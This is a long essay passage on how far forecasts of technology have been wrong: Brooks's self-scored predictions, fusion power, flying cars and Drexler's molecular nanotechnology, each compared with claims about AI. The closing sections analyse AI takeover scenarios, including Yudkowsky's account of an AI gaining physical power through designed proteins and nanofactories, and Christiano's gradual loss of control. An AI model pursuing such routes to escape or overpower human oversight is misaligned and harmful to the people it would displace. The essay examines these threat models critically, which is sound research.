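On 1 January 2018, before the deadlines for many of these promises had passed, Brooks published his own dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight. He committed to reviewing them every year until 2050. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a given year, some "by" a given year, and a few "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

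His predictions have been good, and far better than the executives'. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and people called him a pessimist. In 2025 the share was under 8.5%. He also predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would grow out of research already published. He counts the language models that took off in 2023 as fulfilling this prediction, since the key paper dates from 2017, but he admits he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

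Brooks says he was too optimistic overall. He had hoped that by now a laboratory would have shown a robot carrying a parcel from a van to inside a front door, but none has. He had also expected conversational agents with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and he does not think today's chatbots qualify.

Brooks benefits from the form of his predictions. A claim that something will arrive no earlier than 2028 is correct if it arrives in 2028, in 2090 or never, so a forecaster who makes many such claims does well whenever technology is slow and is not penalized for being far too hopeful. Brooks knows this, and he expects to mark his 2018 predictions about people on Mars as "not wrong" even though he now thinks they were wildly optimistic.

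His definitions also help him. He had predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like such a service, eight years early. He did not count it as a miss, because remote staff help the cars and riders cannot always choose where to get out. In mid-2026 Brooks relaxed the rule on remote staff in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), but for a different prediction, that fifty of the hundred largest American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. This was generous, since it made that prediction easier to refute. If he also applied the relaxed rule to the 2032 prediction, that prediction would look like a miss.

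Brooks declared the outcome of the fifty-city prediction early because he expected Waymo to grow from five cities to ten in 2026 and did not think it could grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo has reached fifteen cities but would still have to more than triple that number in a year to reach fifty, so Brooks will probably be right, though by a smaller margin than he expected.

### How sceptics use the record

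Funk and Smith present the failed predictions as a warning about money. In the passages that Mind Matters quotes, they say the consultancy McKinsey, swayed by IBM's boasts about its Watson system, predicted that nurses would become 30–50% more productive. IBM later withdrew Watson from drug discovery. They also cite the neuroscientist Henry Markram's plan to simulate the human brain. They argue that successful technologies usually begin with everyday practical needs, as the transistor, the home computer and the internet did.

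This is reasonable advice for an investor in 2021, but the history behind it is selective. The internet grew out of a network funded by the American military's research agency, which also funded much of early AI. Funk and Smith also suggest that the futurist Ray Kurzweil talks more about 2045 as his 2029 deadline for human-level AI gets closer. But Kurzweil gave both dates in 2005, for different events, and has kept to both.

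In her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the field's repeated "springs" and winters to four mistakes: treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, describing programs with words like "understand" that overstate what they can do, and thinking of intelligence as separate from the body. She recalls that when she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

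The second mistake explains driverless cars and household robots well. The first is harder to assess than it was in 2021, because language models trained on the narrow task of predicting the next word also learned to translate, write programs and answer exam questions. That narrow success led to much broader abilities, but it does not show that the same path leads to general intelligence. Mitchell does not claim that such intelligence is impossible.

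Evans is the most careful of them about what the history can prove. He calls it a basic fallacy to argue that people who were wrong in the past must be wrong now, and says that past errors only "tell us to hesitate". He contrasts AI research with the Apollo programme, whose engineers knew how far away the moon was and how much thrust they needed. AI researchers can see their rocket rising but don't know the distance. Yet he concludes that, by default, language models will follow the earlier waves of AI and become just more software. He admits that he prefers this answer, which relies on the kind of inference he warned against.

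### Late arrivals

The missed deadlines are good evidence about timing. Simon and Newell predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Brin predicted driverless cars within five years, and it took eight to get them in the suburbs of one city. When someone who is raising money or defending a research programme names a year, it makes sense to expect a later one, especially for wide use rather than a first demonstration. We can't estimate how much later from these cases, because people remember them for being late. Samples that count both accurate and missed forecasts are a better source.

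AI's missed deadlines are weak evidence about feasibility. In 1975 a sceptic could have listed championship chess, speech recognition, translation of ordinary text and driving in traffic as abilities that AI researchers had promised and failed to deliver. Computers have since achieved all four, two of them through methods that looked like dead ends at the time. Someone who predicted failure every year because earlier forecasts had been wrong would have been right about each ability until the year it arrived.

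Late technologies can also matter more than their promoters expected. Brooks gives the example of GPS, which the American military nearly cancelled several times and did not fully trust until the early 2000s. It was meant to help place bombs accurately, but now it also helps synchronize the electrical grid.

Some of the early promises are still unmet, and the sceptics have so far been right about those. Nobody has a robot that can reliably wash an old person or get them out of bed, so Simon's prediction that machines would do "any work that a man can do" is more than forty years overdue.

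None of the missed deadlines tested the prediction in the Life quotation that matters most for AI takeover. Whoever composed the quotation expected a machine of average human intelligence to educate itself to genius level within months. No such machine had appeared by 1978, so the years that followed gave no evidence about how fast one would have improved.

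## Fusion power and flying cars

Sceptics usually cite fusion power or the flying car as the technology that never arrived. The two failed in different ways. The American government has funded fusion research since 1951, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, and nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. Flying cars had flown by 1949, but hardly anyone bought one.

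### How hot, how dense and for how long

Fusion joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, as fission does. The easiest reaction to start uses two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, which combine into a helium nucleus and a neutron and release 17.6 million electronvolts. Unlike a neutron and a uranium nucleus, two hydrogen nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed. A reactor must therefore heat its fuel to more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a *plasma*, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons, and no solid container can hold it. Most experiments hold it with magnetic fields, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Others use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so fast that it burns before it can fly apart.

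In the mid-1950s the British engineer John Lawson worked out what either kind of machine has to achieve. Physicists now often track progress with the *triple product*,

n × T × τ

where n is the number of fuel nuclei in a cubic metre, T is their temperature, and τ is the energy confinement time, roughly how long the plasma would stay hot if the heating stopped. They measure T in thousands of electronvolts (keV), each worth about 11.6 million degrees. In a tokamak at about 20 keV, the triple product has to reach roughly 10²¹ before the fuel releases as much energy as the heating puts in, a point called breakeven.

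*Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) collected these figures for decades of experiments, and *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) updated them. The newer entries include ST40, a small tokamak built by a British company. Its plasma held about 24,500 joules of heat while absorbing 2 million watts, so its confinement time was 24,500 / 2,000,000, or 0.012 seconds. With 5.5 × 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic metre at 9.6 keV, its triple product was 6.3 × 10¹⁸, about 160 times too low for breakeven.

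A high triple product doesn't necessarily mean that a machine is close to breakeven, because longer confinement can make up for low density but not for fuel that is too cold. MagLIF, an American experiment, has passed 10²¹ at only 2.6 keV, which is well short of breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu advise readers to check the temperature behind any claim about the triple product.

The fusion power that laboratories produced rose 100 million-fold in about twenty years, to more than 10 megawatts in the mid-1990s, according to Nuclear News (2002). That is a doubling every nine months, although part of the increase came from switching from plain deuterium to the more reactive mixture with tritium. But two tokamak records from the 1990s still stood in 2025, according to Wurzel and Hsu. An American machine set the record for triple product in 1996, and the Joint European Torus (JET) in England set the record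 for energy gain in 1997, when it released about two-thirds as much energy as its heating supplied. In 2023 JET released more energy in one run than any earlier experiment, but the total was 69 megajoules (19 kilowatt-hours), less than an average American home uses in a day. The gain in that run was only 0.37, though JET's operators were not trying for a higher one.

People who extrapolate progress in AI often rely on curves about as steep as fusion's. That curve held for two decades, then flattened just short of breakeven, when the next step needed a much larger machine.

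### Bhabha's two decades and Britain's false sun

The best-known early promise came from the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over the United Nations conference on peaceful atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955. He said that someone would find a method of releasing fusion energy in a controlled way "within the next two decades", according to the text reproduced by Gateway House, an Indian think tank. Time reported this as a prediction of useful electric power by 1975, adding that some scientists thought him highly optimistic and that he insisted he was being conservative. Bhabha had spoken only of a method, but Time's reading seems fair because he also said controlled fusion would solve the world's energy problems forever. On that reading the prediction was wrong, since nobody was close to building a fusion power plant in 1975.

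According to a story in Modern Power Systems, a reporter at the next conference asked Bhabha how long fusion would take now, and he answered, "Twenty minus two." The story is slightly off, because the next conference was three years later, not two. If it is roughly true, Bhabha kept to his original date, so the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away does not apply to him.

In January 1958, Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell announced that its ring-shaped machine ZETA had probably achieved fusion in hot gas. ZETA had heated deuterium to about five million degrees, and detectors had picked up neutrons. Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, who had split lithium nuclei with Ernest Walton in 1932, told reporters he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from fusion caused by the heat. Newspapers celebrated a man-made sun.

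Physicists at Harwell then measured the neutrons' energies and found that those leaving in one direction had more energy than those leaving in the opposite direction. In a hot gas the nuclei collide from all sides, so no direction should be favoured. The neutrons must have come from a stream of nuclei that electric fields in the unstable plasma had accelerated. Some nuclei were fusing, but because of this acceleration rather than the heat of the gas, so a bigger ZETA would not have become a power source. Harwell withdrew the claim in May. Cockcroft's 90% shows that a leading physicist close to the work could be as wrong in the hopeful direction as Fermi was in the other when he gave a chain reaction a 10% chance.

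### The plan that nobody paid for

Defenders of fusion reply that the promises depended on funding that governments didn't provide. They mainly cite *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement* (1976), a plan from the US Energy Research and Development Administration. It set out five levels of effort, called Logics, and gave a date for a demonstration reactor under every one except the lowest.

| Logic | Level of effort | Demonstration reactor |
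|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level of funding | Might never be built |
| II | Moderate growth, with new projects waiting for money | Early 21st century |
| III | Aggressive, with ample but limited money | Late 1990s (1998 in the reference case) |
| IV | Accelerated, with money a secondary concern | Early to mid-1990s |
| V | Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 |

The plan estimated that Logic II would cost $16.2 billion up to the first demonstration reactor, in 1978 dollars, while the faster Logic IV would cost $14.8 billion. The slower programme would cost more because its running costs would continue for longer.

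Congress wrote the plan's goal into a law that President Carter signed in October 1980. The energy crisis was ending, and Ronald Reagan took office three months later. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* recounts that the government never carried out the law and cut the fusion budget. A popular chart shows actual American spending falling below even the lowest of the five Logics. Idea Machines' *Fusion, Planning, Programs, and Politics with Stephen Dean*, an interview with the man who led the planning, lists the chart as the "notorious fusion never plot".

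The chart is good evidence against calling the plan a broken promise, because the forecast of a reactor in 1998 depended on money that didn't come. But the chart doesn't show that the money would have been enough. Under Logic III alone, the plan's date ranged from 1995 to 2005, depending on how well the physics and engineering turned out. Even a large tokamak that the government did fund was late. Under the plan, it was to start in mid-1981 and be the first to burn deuterium and tritium, but it started in December 1982 and did not use tritium until 1993.

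ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, is stronger evidence that money was not the only obstacle. Its designers want 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, though it won't generate electricity. When seven partners, including the United States, China and the European Union, signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to switch it on in 2016. ITER's 2024 schedule has research beginning in 2034 and the first use of deuterium and tritium in 2039. The project has had tens of billions of dollars and will still start at least eighteen years late.

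### The bomb came first

Humans first released enormous amounts of energy from fusion on 1 November 1952, when the United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen bomb on a Pacific atoll. The explosion was equivalent to 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 700 times the Hiroshima bomb, and left a crater where there had been an island. President Truman had ordered work on such weapons less than three years earlier.

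A hydrogen bomb avoids most of the difficulty that Lawson described. A fission explosion heats and compresses the fusion fuel, which burns before it can fly apart, and the device doesn't have to survive. A power plant has to release the same kind of energy in small, steady amounts inside a machine that lasts for decades. Bhabha knew about the bomb when he made his prediction, and a working weapon understandably made a power plant look like a matter of engineering.

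Sceptics should be careful about citing fusion for reassurance. Fusion power is more than fifty years behind the date Bhabha predicted, but the hydrogen bomb arrived quickly. A technology may be able to do great damage before people can control it well enough to sell it.

### Fusion in late 2026

The first controlled fusion experiment to pass breakeven worked like a tiny hydrogen bomb. On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired its lasers at a fuel capsule and got back 1.5 times the energy they had delivered. Wurzel and Hsu report that by May 2025 the facility had passed breakeven eight times and reached a gain of 4.13. That exceeds the gain of 2 that Lawson had set as the threshold for a useful reactor.

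The gain compares the fusion energy only with the laser light that reaches the target. Making about 2 megajoules of that light takes roughly 300 megajoules of electricity, and the record shot produced 8.6 megajoules, about 3% of what the lasers drew from the grid. A power plant would need far more efficient lasers that could fire several times a second, while the present ones need hours between shots.

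No other machine had produced net energy by August 2026, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post on the blog of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS). CFS is an American company that expects its own tokamak, SPARC, to be next. Its magnets are made from a newer superconductor and produce stronger fields, which can hold a plasma in a much smaller machine than ITER. Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reports that CFS has raised $4 billion, by its own estimate about 30% of all the capital in the fusion industry, and that more than fifty companies are now trying to sell fusion power.

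Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) plans to switch on SPARC, a demonstration machine that will not supply electricity, in 2027. In the Los Angeles Times' promotional feature *The 'Power Move'* (2026), the company's marketing chief refers to that date when he calls it a myth that fusion is always thirty years away: "It's actually two years away." But the joke about thirty years concerns power plants. CFS said in 2021 that it would show net energy by 2025. In July 2026 its chief executive said SPARC was about 80% complete but had no news about when it would be finished. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) expects its commercial plant to turn 1,100 megawatts of fusion power into 400 megawatts of electricity for the grid in the early 2030s. That would be nearly sixty years after Bhabha's date, and a working plant could still sell its power at a bad price, as fission plants did despite the promise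 of electricity "too cheap to meter".

### Cars that flew

Robert Fulton, an American inventor, flew his Airphibian in 1946 and got a federal certificate for it in 1950. Moulton Taylor's Aerocar first flew in 1949 and got its certificate in 1956. It could tow its folded wings and tail along the road as a trailer. A manufacturer agreed to mass-produce the Aerocar if Taylor could find 500 buyers, but he found only about half that many, and only six were built.

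Buyers had good reasons to hesitate. Bumpers and a road gearbox add useless weight in flight, and wings get in the way on the road. Anyone who could afford an Aerocar could probably afford a light aircraft and a car, each better at its own job. The Aerocar also needed a runway, so its owner still had to drive to one airfield and from another.

Flying was also harder and more dangerous than driving. An American private pilot needs at least forty hours of flight training. In 1947 a Convair flying car prototype ran out of fuel and crashed, reportedly because the pilot had read the car's fuel gauge instead of the aircraft's. American private flying today has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. At 120 miles per hour, that is one per 12 million miles, compared with about one death per 92 million miles on American roads.

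The flying car of popular imagination takes off from the driveway, which would remove the need for a runway but requires much more power. The least power that can keep a machine hovering is

P = √(W³ / (2ρA))

where W is its weight in newtons, ρ the density of air (about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre) and A the total area its rotors sweep. Suppose a one-tonne machine has rotors that together cover ten square metres, about the size of a parked car. It needs nearly 200 kilowatts, some 260 horsepower, before any losses. A small aeroplane of the same weight can cruise on roughly a quarter of that. The air below the rotors would rush downwards at about 40 metres per second, faster than a hurricane-force wind. Larger rotors need less power and make less wind, but they turn the car into a helicopter, and neighbours don't like those either.

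### Hall's case against the regulators

J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and writer on nanotechnology, argues in his 2018 book *Where Is My Flying Car?* that flying cars were technically within reach, but that regulation, lawsuits and a culture suspicious of energy stopped them from improving. He starts from the long growth in energy use that Henry Adams had noticed, which Hall puts at about 7% a year over some three centuries. He says that energy use per person in the United States stopped growing in the 1970s. In his account, flying cars and cheap nuclear power both depended on an abundance of energy that never came.

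His best evidence comes from small aircraft. American manufacturers delivered almost 18,000 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed the cost of lawsuits over accidents, some involving decades-old aircraft. In 1994 Congress limited their liability for older models, and deliveries recovered to around 3,000 a year by the mid-2000s. So the lawsuits probably did substantial damage, but limiting liability brought back only a fraction of the lost deliveries.

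The dates are a bigger problem for Hall. Taylor had regulators' approval in 1956, when energy use was still growing quickly and the worst of the lawsuits were well in the future, but he couldn't find 500 customers. Hall can answer that better models would have followed in a friendlier country. That may be true, but it is hard to test because nobody built those models.

### Air taxis without fares

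The closest thing to a flying car today is the electric air taxi, or eVTOL (electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft). It does not drive on roads. A professional pilot or a computer flies it, so passengers need no training, and they share the cost. Its several small electric rotors are meant to be quieter than a helicopter's.

Air taxis have come with clearer promises than the flying car ever had. Much of the older disappointment rests on magazine covers and cartoons, which set no deadline. *The Jetsons*, the cartoon people cite most often, takes place in 2062. Uber's air taxi division said its service would start in 2023. Joby Aviation, which bought the division, aimed for 2024, and manufacturers later moved their targets to 2025 and 2026. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) found that nobody bought an air taxi ticket in the United States that year, and that no eVTOL had yet earned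 the type certificate required for regular American passenger service. *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Joby and its rival Archer now aim for 2027.

Some electric aircraft are already doing useful work. Two of them carried a genetically modified pig heart in relay from Virginia to Baltimore under a federal trial programme, but they took off from runways like ordinary aeroplanes. Calvin's *Beta Wins FAA Approval for Taking Potential Customers on Flights* (2026) reports that their maker, Beta Technologies, was the first company to get federal approval to take potential customers on demonstration flights. Archer's aircraft has also been using a runway, in Los Angeles, because no pilot has yet flown it through the change from vertical take-off to forward flight. Berliner Zeitung's *Flugtaxi über Los Angeles* adds that noise, landing sites and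 local acceptance remain open questions there. Dubai was aiming for a commercial launch in 2026, but Khaleej Times' *UAE flying taxis* (2026) reports that regulators were still going through the requirements with Joby in October.

China is further ahead. The company EHang has Chinese certificates for a pilotless two-seater that can fly for up to 25 minutes. EHang (2026) says the aircraft already provides "routine commercial trial services" in two cities, and Yan's (2026) *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* reports more than 5,000 passenger flights in one of them, Hefei. But reporters who visited Hefei in August found the aircraft mainly carrying invited guests, with no general ticket sales, according to Soha's *Taxi bay Trung Quốc sắp thử ở Hà Nội*. The planned fare for a sightseeing flight was 299 yuan, about $40.

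This gives Hall some support, since EHang had its main certificates and in June was still waiting for one more approval. But Archer's unfinished transition to forward flight is an engineering problem that a regulator would be reckless to ignore. Air taxis seem to be in much the same position as driverless cars before 2020, with real demonstrations, repeated delays and no service the public can simply use.

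### Late reactors, unwanted cars and AI

A sceptic who thinks superintelligence is further away than its promoters say can fairly cite fusion. Fusion scientists understood the basic physics, knew from the sun that fusion works, and improved their machines exponentially for twenty years, but their predicted dates were still wrong by decades. Two differences weaken the comparison. A new fusion machine can take ten or twenty years to build, while an AI company can train a new model and learn from the result within months. AI companies also have far more money than fusion researchers ever had, so they can try more approaches at once. However, if AI stalls, its promoters will not be able to blame the budget, as fusion's promoters can.

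The flying car supports a different argument, that people may decline to use a machine that works. This applies to forecasts that every office will soon replace its staff with AI, because offices, like drivers in 1956, can compare the price and inconvenience with what they already have. It applies less directly to an AI takeover, which by definition would happen against people's wishes, whereas the Aerocar needed willing buyers. Weak demand could slow the spread of AI systems and shrink budgets for building stronger ones, but a few companies could still keep developing them for their own use.

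Fusion power and flying cars don't support the claim that superintelligence is impossible. Fusion has worked in bombs since 1952, and Taylor's car flew. A sceptic who makes that claim has to identify a physical or mathematical limit on machine intelligence, and sixty years of delays in building fusion power plants are not evidence of one.

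## Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology would use tiny machines to build things by putting molecules exactly where a designer wants them. The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed it in the 1980s, and enthusiasts later expected it by 2010 or 2015. It still does not exist, so it belongs with fusion power among the overpromised technologies. It also appears in some of the best-known accounts of AI takeover, in which a superintelligence invents it and uses it to gain power over the physical world. If it is impossible, or would take even a superintelligence decades to develop, those accounts need another way for the superintelligence to gain that power.

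### Drexler's machines

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid or gas, where the ingredients collide at random. Drexler wanted machines to hold the reacting molecules and push them together at a chosen spot, a method called *mechanosynthesis*. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined robots called assemblers that could do this and copy themselves. Baum (2003) wrote in *Nanotechnology* that in the book Drexler expected assemblers to make anything precisely and without pollution, bring something close to immortality and open up the solar system.

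In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis at MIT, Drexler worked out a design for a desktop factory. Its smallest devices would join molecules into parts, and conveyors would carry the parts to larger devices that would join them into bigger parts. He expected the factory to be fast because small machines move shorter distances. If a metre-long robot arm makes one movement per second, an arm a million times shorter, with its tip travelling at the same speed, makes a million. It can therefore handle its own weight in parts a million times as often.

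Even so, one such machine would be too slow to build anything on a human scale. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, and a machine that placed a billion atoms per second would need 19 million years to assemble them. The plan therefore depends on machines that build more machines, and this ability is also what frightened people.

### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a replicator that copies itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would become about 69 billion. He calculated that the copies would outweigh the earth within two days if they did not run out of material first. He warned that hardy replicators might outcompete living things and consume them, a danger that became known as "grey goo". In the same book, he named "thinking machines" as the other basic threat to life on earth.

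A short doubling time is not enough to make a self-copying machine dangerous. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can copy itself in about 1,200 seconds, but it has not overrun the earth, because it runs out of food and other organisms eat it. The essay *grey goo is unlikely* notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and that a machine made largely of a rare material would face the same problem. The danger therefore depends on whether a machine could beat bacteria at finding materials and surviving in the open, which Drexler's arithmetic does not address.

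Drexler himself moved away from the idea of grey goo. In 2003 he wrote that his factories would contain no roaming, replicating nanobots. A year later he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing does not need free-living replicators, though someone might still build them on purpose. By then the computer scientist Bill Joy had spread the alarm in a magazine essay, and Michael Crichton had written a novel about it. The psychologist Steven Pinker has since included grey goo in a list of technological scares.

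### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. Smalley said that reading *Engines of Creation* had started his own work in nanotechnology. But in his September 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive.

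Finney's *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics* (2001) reproduces Smalley's argument at length. The electrons bonding one atom to another respond to every atom nearby, so a robot arm that inserts an atom must also control the neighbouring atoms. Smalley thought this would take an extra arm for each neighbour. The arms would have to work in a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across, and a cube of diamond that size holds only about 176 atoms. Because the arms are also made of atoms, they could not all fit, which he called the *fat fingers* problem. The atom would also stick to the arm that carried it, so the arm often could not release it in the right place, which he called the *sticky fingers* problem. He considered both problems fundamental.

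Drexler replied in an open letter that assemblers do not need such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which make proteins, do precise chemistry without gripping each atom. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to hold the molecule and bring its reactive part to the right place.

This is a good answer to the fat fingers argument. Like Newcomb, Smalley made the mistake of assuming a design that nobody had to use. He had some basis for it, though, because *Engines of Creation* had promised machines that could place atoms in almost any reasonable arrangement.

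In his reply, which Baum's article prints with the other letters, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. He then asked where the robot would get its enzymes and how it would notice a damaged one. He argued that enzymes work only in water, and that living things cannot make steel, a silicon crystal or a laser. He concluded that an assembler working in water could not make most modern materials, and that one working without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, reported Smalley's acceptance of enzymes as a concession, which it was, but he made it in order to argue that either kind of assembler would face a serious problem.

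Drexler answered that his factories would be dry and contain no enzymes. He argued that positioning the molecules would do much of what water does in a cell, bringing the right ones together at the right angle and keeping the wrong ones apart. He expected well-chosen ingredients to allow millions of operations per second, as reliable as the switches in a computer. In his last letter, Smalley compared this to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He wrote that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list". He ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of scaring children.

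By then Smalley had stopped claiming a fundamental barrier and argued only that the list of things that could be made this way was short. This weaker claim was much harder to refute. He was also wrong that enzymes work only in water, since Alexander Klibanov of MIT had shown in the 1980s that some work in almost dry organic solvents. But Drexler had only calculations. He wrote that his analysis had withstood a decade of scrutiny, which meant little because hardly anyone had tried to test it in a laboratory.

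In his open letter, Drexler quoted Smalley's own rule of thumb that someone who calls a thing possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, and someone who calls it impossible is probably wrong. Drexler did underestimate how long molecular nanotechnology would take, while Smalley's claim that it was impossible has yet to be tested.

### The word, the money and the review

Drexler said he had introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s, but the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974 for very precise machining. By 1990 other people were applying it to chip-making and synthetic chemistry. Government funding then settled the word on a broad meaning. The US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* reports that Congress had provided a total of about $21.8 billion through 2016.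 The report describes the field as the control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which covers coatings, catalysts, computer chips and Smalley's carbon tubes. Drexler renamed his goal "molecular manufacturing".

The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to Drexler, complained that politicians thought they were investing in his vision while the industry had more modest aims, such as stain-free trousers. A later article in the journal said that virtually all the federal money had gone to "far more mundane" research. Claims that nanotechnology arrived or failed therefore need to specify whether they mean Drexler's vision or this more modest work.

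A law of 3 December 2003, two days after the Drexler–Smalley letters appeared, ordered a review of whether molecules could assemble themselves into useful products. In its answer, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), an expert committee found that they could for materials and simple devices. In complex products, errors accumulate. If each step fails with probability p, the chance that n steps all succeed is

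(1 − p)ⁿ

If each assembly step has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a product that takes a million steps comes out right 37% of the time, and one that takes ten million comes out right about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and factories check for errors and discard bad parts, which simple self-assembly cannot do.

The committee also chose to consider Drexler's factories. It found that the arguments for them used accepted science but lacked experiments on many of the key ideas. Nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would eventually be. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and to present-day studies of space elevators. A rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison favours neither side.

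The review did not support Smalley's "never". The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning silicon at the scale of atoms, and calculated that industry would reach that scale in about forty years if it kept halving its smallest features every five years. Eight halvings would reduce the 90-nanometre features of the time to 0.35 nanometres. The committee advised funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* has an accurate headline, but the committee also wrote that the existing arguments did not amount to a research plan.

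### Nanotechnology in takeover stories

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) used molecular nanotechnology to explain how an AI that starts with only an internet connection could act on the physical world. In his scenario, the AI designs proteins, gets laboratories to make them, and uses them to build crude molecular machines that build better ones. He imagined this taking about a week once the AI could work out how proteins fold. A mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person would do about 19,000 years of thinking in that week. He added that this was only the method he could think of, and that a smarter mind might find a better one.

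Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* uses the same example and calls it a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because any route a human can think of is also available to something far smarter. This argument holds only if the route works. Yudkowsky relies on Drexler's analysis to show that it does, but the 2006 committee could not tell whether such systems would perform as calculated. Calling the example a lower bound therefore seems too strong, since nobody has built such a machine.

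Refuting Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example would not refute the claim that AI could take over. *What Failure Looks Like*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes people losing control of AI systems without nanotechnology. The example matters mainly to the claim that a takeover could be fast, because an AI that had to rely on ordinary factories and human workers would take longer to become independent of people.

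### The laboratory record

The most detailed check of the example is *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It traces the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's name for his imagined machines, to a tweet Yudkowsky wrote in September 2021. The phrase does not appear in the scientific literature, but the literature does describe diamondoids, which are small, very stable cages of carbon and hydrogen, and a project that aimed to build with them.

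Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who followed Drexler, led the Nanofactory Collaboration from the early 2000s. Its *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the goal as a machine, perhaps small enough to fit on a desk, that turns simple ingredients such as propane into large diamondoid products. As far as titotal could tell, every publication the collaboration listed was theoretical or computational.

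One of these papers illustrates the sticky fingers problem with a calculation about placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, using a cage-shaped tool bonded to the pair. Attaching the pair to the surface is easy because it releases about 3 electronvolts. Pulling the tool away without the pair takes about 5 electronvolts, while pulling the pair off with it takes only about 3. In simulations, a germanium-tipped tool failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five, and a silicon-tipped one failed every time. The tools could also fuse with each other if they touched. A later paper claimed that the germanium tool works every time, but titotal doubts this.

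Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham. He had written a sceptical critique of the idea in 2004, but he supported the research and began experiments in 2008. Before placing atoms on diamond, his group had to get a clear image of the surface with a microscope that probes it with a fine tip. When the last few atoms of the tip were out of place, the group had to move it to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. After ten months they had a few blurred images. They moved to silicon, where they used the tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch.

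The predicted dates have not held up either. In 1995 Drexler roughly estimated that molecular nanotechnology would arrive in 2015. In 1999, the year he turned twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that it would come by 2010. The collaboration planned to have large-scale parallel assembly by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (Kurzweil, 2003) predicted that nanotechnology would provide tools against poverty and disease by the 2020s, a decade with three years left. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) concluded that the technology did not exist and might not be feasible. At the 2023 rate of research, titotal guessed, it was at least sixty years away, if it ever came.

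### What a superintelligence would change

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the rate of human research was irrelevant, because the question was whether a million superintelligences could develop the technology in a few years. He put the chance that they would build some very powerful nanofactory at about 50%, and the chance that it would be made of diamondoid at about 5%. He called these numbers guesses and thought titotal's were no better.

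They disagreed less about physics than this exchange suggests. Kokotajlo was 95% confident, and titotal more than 95%, that some self-replicating machine more impressive than today's microbes is possible. They differed over what would slow a superintelligence down. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck, since someone has to order parts, prepare samples and find out what went wrong. Even good simulations can take weeks on a supercomputer, a delay that a Go program doesn't face. Kokotajlo thought that superintelligences with many obedient human helpers could build an automated laboratory within a year or two. That assumes they already command a large number of people, so in his version nanotechnology would help an already powerful AI much more than one with only an internet connection.

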